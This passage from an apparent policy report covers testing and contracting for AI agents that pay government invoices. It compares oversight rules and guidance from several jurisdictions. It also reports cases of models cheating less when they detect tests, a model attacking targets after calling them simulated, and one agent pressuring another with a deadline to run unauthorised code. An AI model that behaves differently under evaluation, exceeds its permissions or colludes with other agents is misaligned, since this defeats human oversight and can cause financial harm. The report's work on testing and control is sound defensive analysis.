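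A small experiment tried to measure the effect directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2), but hardly changed for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

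Mythos 5 had the opposite problem, because it used the idea that it was in a simulation as an excuse to behave badly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's incident in a simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets weren't real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model has written that it is in a simulation.

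It is hard to know why newer models do better. Anthropic credits improved training for at least part of the change, while AISI raises the possibility that the models recognise the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations could be true. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

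For a buyer, this makes a failed test more informative than a passed one. An agent that changes the wrong bank account during a trial has a real fault, but one that behaves perfectly may be reliable or may have recognised the trial. The office can easily repeat peralice's experiment by telling the agent in half the runs that it is being tested and comparing the results. It can also let the agent work on live email for a few weeks, with a clerk approving each action before it takes effect to catch mistakes.

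### Teams of agents

Many products divide work among several agents, and the group may perform badly even when each agent does well. One possible problem is diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent checks less carefully because it relies on another to catch mistakes. Making one agent clearly responsible for safety might help, but the buyer would have to test whether it does.

Suppose the payments office uses one agent to read suppliers' emails and another to check each change before it goes through. In separate trials, each catches 90% of fraudulent requests. If they work just as carefully together, and whether one misses a request is unrelated to whether the other does, only 1% will get past both. But if each relies on the other and catches only 60%, 16% will get through, more than the 10% that either missed alone. These numbers are invented, but the office can measure the real ones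 by sending fraudulent requests to the two agents working together during the trial.

The Hugging Face incident shows a more active kind of influence. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems because it reasoned that its task didn't call for harming real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. An office that runs several agents should check whether one can persuade another to make a payment it had refused.

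## How far existing rules cover agents

A buyer needs to control what an agent can do as well as test how it behaves, because limits on its actions still work when tests have missed a fault. For example, one agent can't cause another to make a bad payment if neither can pay anyone without a clerk's approval. The main testing and procurement rules cover some of these limits, mostly because they apply to computer systems in general. Guidance written for agents covers many more, but it isn't binding.

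### What a buyer has to control

An agent needs its own account, separate from any employee's, so that the office can trace each action to the agent or employee that took it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends making a person or department answerable for each agent. It also recommends, as a rule of thumb, that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If a clerk can't approve payments above $5,000, the clerk's agent shouldn't be able to either.

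An agent's security depends as much on the tools it can reach as on its own permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six cybersecurity agencies, describes an office that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted account did everything. The guidance recommends keeping an approved list of tools and versions, and checking the agent's authority at each request.

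People should approve actions that are irreversible or could do serious harm, and IMDA counts payments among them. It prefers to enforce approval through the system's design rather than instructions to the model. If someone hijacks the agent, it may ignore an instruction to get approval, but a payment system that requires a clerk's approval will still reject payments without it. Clerks get tired and start to trust an agent that is usually right, so IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change its actions. If an agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and the clerk rejects only 0.2%, the clerk is missing at least nine errors in ten.

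The office also needs logs that the agent can't edit, and a way to stop the agent and undo its work. Disabling the agent's account can be enough to stop it, but undoing its work is harder. The office can restore a database record from a backup, but it may never recover money sent to a thief.

Finally, the office has to control changes to the agent's model, tools and instructions. IMDA advises deciding in advance which changes will trigger a review. Rewording a prompt might need only a quick check, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full review.

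### Seven sets of rules compared

In the table, a rule covers something by implication if it imposes a general duty that a buyer or regulator could reasonably apply to agents.

| Rules | Covered expressly | Covered by implication | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memoranda | Human oversight, a fail-safe where practicable, and monitoring for changes (M-25-21, minimum practices for high-impact AI) | Approval of particular actions, as a form of oversight (M-25-21); tests of the agent's tools, as part of the product (M-25-22) | The agent's identity, a list of permitted tools, undoing actions |
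| GSA clause | Records of which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved, suspension, notice of harmful changes (552.239-7001) | Tests of actions, through the right to run benchmarks on the whole product (552.239-7001) | Approval of actions, a list of permitted tools, undoing actions |
| Defence act for fiscal 2026 | Protection of AI systems from tampering and insiders (section 1513) | Logs, as part of continuous monitoring (section 1513) | The agent's own permissions, approval of actions, undoing actions |
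| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement over the use of force, and a way to switch functions off (section 1.2); tests after changes (section 3) | Logs, because people must be able to audit the technology (section 1.2) | Agents that aren't part of a weapon |
| JSP 936 | Conditions of use, tests after changes, an end to use that causes severe harm (part 1) | Permissions and tools, if the project includes them in the conditions of use (part 1) | A separate identity for the agent, undoing actions |
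| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs (article 12), a way to stop the system (article 14), agreements with suppliers of tools (article 25(4)), reassessment after substantial changes (article 43) | Permissions, as part of cybersecurity (article 15) | The agent's identity, a list of permitted tools, approval of most actions |
| FedRAMP | Access limits, tamper-resistant logs, recovery from incidents (Key Security Indicators); notice of changes (Significant Change Notification) | The agent's identity, if it has its own account (Key Security Indicators) | Approval of actions, undoing a wrong payment, access that the agency itself grants |

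The rules are strongest on monitoring and changes, which any computer system needs, and weakest on approving and undoing actions, which matter much more once software can act alone. The EU AI Act has one precise approval rule, Article 14(5), which generally requires two people to confirm a match from a remote face recognition system before an authority acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for payments, though lawmakers could write one.

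Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override or reverse its output. This works well for a recommendation, which an official can ignore, but cancelling an agent's decision to make a payment doesn't bring the money back once it has left the bank.

FedRAMP has the most detailed rules on permissions, but they apply to the provider's service. If an agency gives an agent an administrator's account in the agency's own payment system, the service can keep its certification even though the agent has far more access than it needs.

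GSA's clause already applies to agents in new GSA contracts, but it originated in data protection, which limits its usefulness for agents. According to Letson and colleagues, the June draft required the contractor's audit logs to track how the system processed data without capturing the data itself. That would keep a contractor's staff from reading claimants' files. But a log without the supplier's name and account number can't show where a payment went, so the agency should keep its own full log.

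### Guidance written for agents

The joint guidance has the widest official backing. CISA (2026) announced it on May 1 with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Issuing payments without human approval isn't such a task, so an agency following the advice would have the agent prepare payments and an employee release them. The guidance also recommends expanding an agent's autonomy in stages, as the organisation learns how the agent behaves.

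In their purchasing advice, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer buyers to US guidance on the software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product. With this list, an agency that hears of a flaw in a document scanner can check whether its agent uses that scanner. The list won't include the outside services the agent calls while it works, so the buyer should ask for a list of those too.

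Singapore's framework is more practical about testing. IMDA launched it on January 22, 2026, and published a revision in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent calls the right tools in the right order, with the right inputs and permissions. Testers should examine the whole workflow and repeat each test, because the same agent can act differently on the same request. They should test agents both separately and together.

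One of the framework's case studies shows why the workflow matters. Google and Singaporean government bodies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details the application didn't need. In its recorded reasoning, it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it knew. A test that checked only whether the form was complete would have missed this.

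GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, introduced coding agents in stages. It began with its own employees and low-risk systems, and did not allow connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking agents to software. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a route to approved tools. When IMDA published the case study, GovTech was starting to extend access to other agencies, with outside contractors to follow. The case study gives no error rates, so it can't show how much harm this caution prevented, but a government office could copy the sequence at little cost.

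The US work is less advanced. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* launched the initiative in February 2026 through the centre then called CAISI. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. NIST also asked for comments on agent security and on a concept paper about identity and authorization. By autumn it was still explaining the basics of identity in blog posts, including Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

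NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of system. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced plans to cover single agents and groups of agents. NIST has published an annotated outline for predictive AI, but its project page still lists the two agent overlays as proposed use cases.

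The overlays may be the easiest to make binding. Federal agencies already choose security controls from SP 800-53, so an official could make an agent overlay a condition of an authorization to operate without a new law. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's work on agents could influence procurement requirements. But the overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they could require an agent to have its own account but probably couldn't require it to read an invoice correctly.

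In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but suggests that the practices may also apply to those who deploy them. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work. The Hugging Face attack, which came after OpenAI restarted its tests, illustrates the need for this practice.

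The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. A hijacked agent that pays a thief would not count, because the thief gave the instruction. An agency that copies the practices into a contract should use a broader definition, so that the supplier also has to report hijackings.

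None of this guidance binds an agency or its suppliers by itself, and none of it appears to have become a standard term in government contracts. A buyer can make the recommendations binding for its own purchase by writing them into the contract. A specific requirement, such as keeping a list of approved tools, would be easier to enforce than "follow best practice for agents" because a supplier can't easily dispute whether it kept the list.

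### The containment proposal in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would regulate the developers of the most advanced models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with support from both parties. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it was drawn from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and a developer's duties would depend on its size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

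After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, tried to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that he was also pushing for a committee to consider the bill in September. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have become law.

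A containment rule for developers could make attacks like the one on Hugging Face less likely, but it would do little to protect an agency that gives a released agent too much access to the agency's bank details. The bill's incident reports might help agencies more, if they could see the reports before choosing a model.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a US civilian agency buys an agent to process the 2,000 invoices it receives each month. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order, checks the supplier's bank account and sends the payment. An integrator built the agent on a large developer's model and sells it through a GSA contract.

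Most of the seven sets of rules would not require the agency to test the payment step:

- OMB's M-25-21 requires testing for high-impact uses, but paying suppliers probably isn't one. An agent that decided benefit claims before paying them would be.
- M-25-22 requires the agency to test products before choosing one, as far as practicable. This should include payments, since they are the point of the product, but the memorandum doesn't mention them.
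- GSA's clause lets the agency test the product as the integrator has set it up, but doesn't make it do so.
- FedRAMP would check the security of the cloud service.
- Section 1513 and Directive 3000.09 don't apply to a civilian agency's invoices.

The result would be much the same in an EU city, because Annex III of the AI Act doesn't list paying suppliers as a high-risk use. The British defence ministry would have a stronger duty, since JSP 936 requires a project to show that its AI performs acceptably in all the conditions it is meant for.

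An older US law protects the payment step more than any of the AI rules do. It requires an authorized official to certify a payment before the government makes it, and the official can be personally liable if the certificate is wrong (31 U.S.C. 3325 and 3528). An AI agent can't legally certify payments. The Government Accountability Office can excuse an official who relied on official records and couldn't have found the mistake with reasonable diligence. Officials who certify 500 payments at once can't recheck them all, so they have a strong personal reason to want the agent that prepared them tested.

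The agency could run that test on a copy of its payment system that isn't connected to a bank. The test would include duplicate invoices, bills for more than the order, and emails asking to change a bank account. The agency should also cut the connection halfway through some payments, because an agent that gets no confirmation may try again and pay twice. If the agent handled 300 varied invoices without an error, its error rate would probably be below about 1%, which could still mean 20 wrong payments a month.

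The agency therefore needs limits as well. Requiring a clerk to approve payments above $5,000 would help, but a thief who knew the limit could send ten invoices for $4,900 each. The agency could also cap the total the agent can pay each day and require approval for any new bank account. One of Singapore's case studies comes from Terminal 3, a data privacy company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets which records the agent can use and the total it can pay, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology, so its account is partly advertising, but a spending cap doesn't need special hardware.

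### When the agent uses another company's tool

Now suppose the agent uses a fourth company's service to check bank accounts, and that company has no contract with the agency. The service wrongly confirms a thief's account, and the agent pays $80,000 into it. Responsibility depends largely on who connected the service to the agent.

| Who connected the service | Who answers to the agency | Whether GSA's clause binds the service's owner |
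|---|---|---|
| The integrator, as part of the product | The integrator, as prime contractor | Only if the service uses a language model that processes the agency's data |
| The agency's staff, after delivery | Probably nobody, unless the agency accepted terms with the owner that give it a claim | Probably not, because the owner isn't the integrator's supplier |
| The agent, which found the service online | Unclear, unless the contract covers tools the agent chooses | Probably not, because nobody has agreed to the clause |

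In the first case, GSA's flow-down leaves a gap, because an ordinary tool can be as dangerous for an agent as a faulty model. For example, a service that looks up accounts in an ordinary database receives government data but has no language model, so the integrator probably doesn't have to pass the clause on to the service's supplier.

The integrator is responsible to the agency but may not repay the $80,000. The FAR's standard terms for commercial purchases (clause 52.212-4) have long excluded a contractor's liability for consequential damages from defects in accepted products, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. The integrator could argue that the lost payment falls under consequential damages. If it had to pay, it might recover little from the service's owner, whose online terms could limit claims to a few months' fees.

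The third case is the hardest to fit into any contract. GSA's June draft, according to Letson and colleagues, would have required 30 days' notice before a contractor added a company to the supply chain, but an agent that picks its own tools can add one in a second. For payments, the simplest answer is to forbid such additions and have the software block any tool that isn't on the approved list.

The EU AI Act handles outside tools better where it applies, because the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the tools' suppliers. IMDA recommends settling each side's duties by contract and asking the owners of outside tools for features such as access logs. If an owner refuses, the buyer can look for another tool or give the agent a narrower job. In one of IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD keeps agents that come with its suppliers' software inside that software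 unless it has approved a wider use.

The agency could settle most of this before signing. The contract would list the tools the agent may use and make the integrator responsible for the tools it connects, including any faulty payments they cause. The integrator will probably charge more for this or ask for a limit on its liability. Even so, the agency can then compare the price of that commitment with the cost of having a clerk check every new bank account.

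### Do agents need their own tests and clauses?

There is a good case for relying on general rules. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend handling AI security within existing cybersecurity frameworks, because AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. Security staff already know how to restrict an account, protect a log and cut off a compromised program. Finance offices have long had one person prepare a payment and another approve it. In the payment example, an old law on certifying officials provides a safeguard that OMB's memoranda lack.

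Special rules for agents also have to define an agent, and IMDA acknowledges there is no consensus on a definition. A supplier could call its product "workflow automation" to avoid an agent clause, while an office using a simple program to file documents could have to complete unnecessary paperwork. An agent standard would also add to the existing overlap between FedRAMP and GSA's clause.

But general security rules are mainly designed to stop people from doing things they aren't allowed to do, and an agent can cause a loss while using only the access it was given. If it misreads an invoice and pays $18,000 instead of $1,800, the account had permission to pay and the log is complete. The joint guidance warns that controls designed for people don't always carry over to agents. A clerk who receives 50 requests to change bank details in one morning will probably ask a colleague about them, while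 an agent might process all 50 before anyone questions them.

Agents most clearly need separate requirements for testing, because neither a benchmark of a model's answers nor a security assessment covers the payment step. The joint guidance recommends developing evaluations specifically for agents. It also warns that existing methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, so it would be premature to write the same pass mark into every contract. An agency can still require tests on its own invoices and set its own standard for them.

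General rules are therefore enough for identity, access and logs, as long as someone applies them to the agent's account as strictly as to an employee's. Contracts need specific terms for approval, outside tools and undoing mistakes, because the existing rules mostly leave these out. Those terms could avoid having to define an agent by covering any software that can send money, delete records or contact the public without a person's approval. The document-filing program would be exempt, and the invoice agent would be covered even if the integrator sold it as workflow automation.
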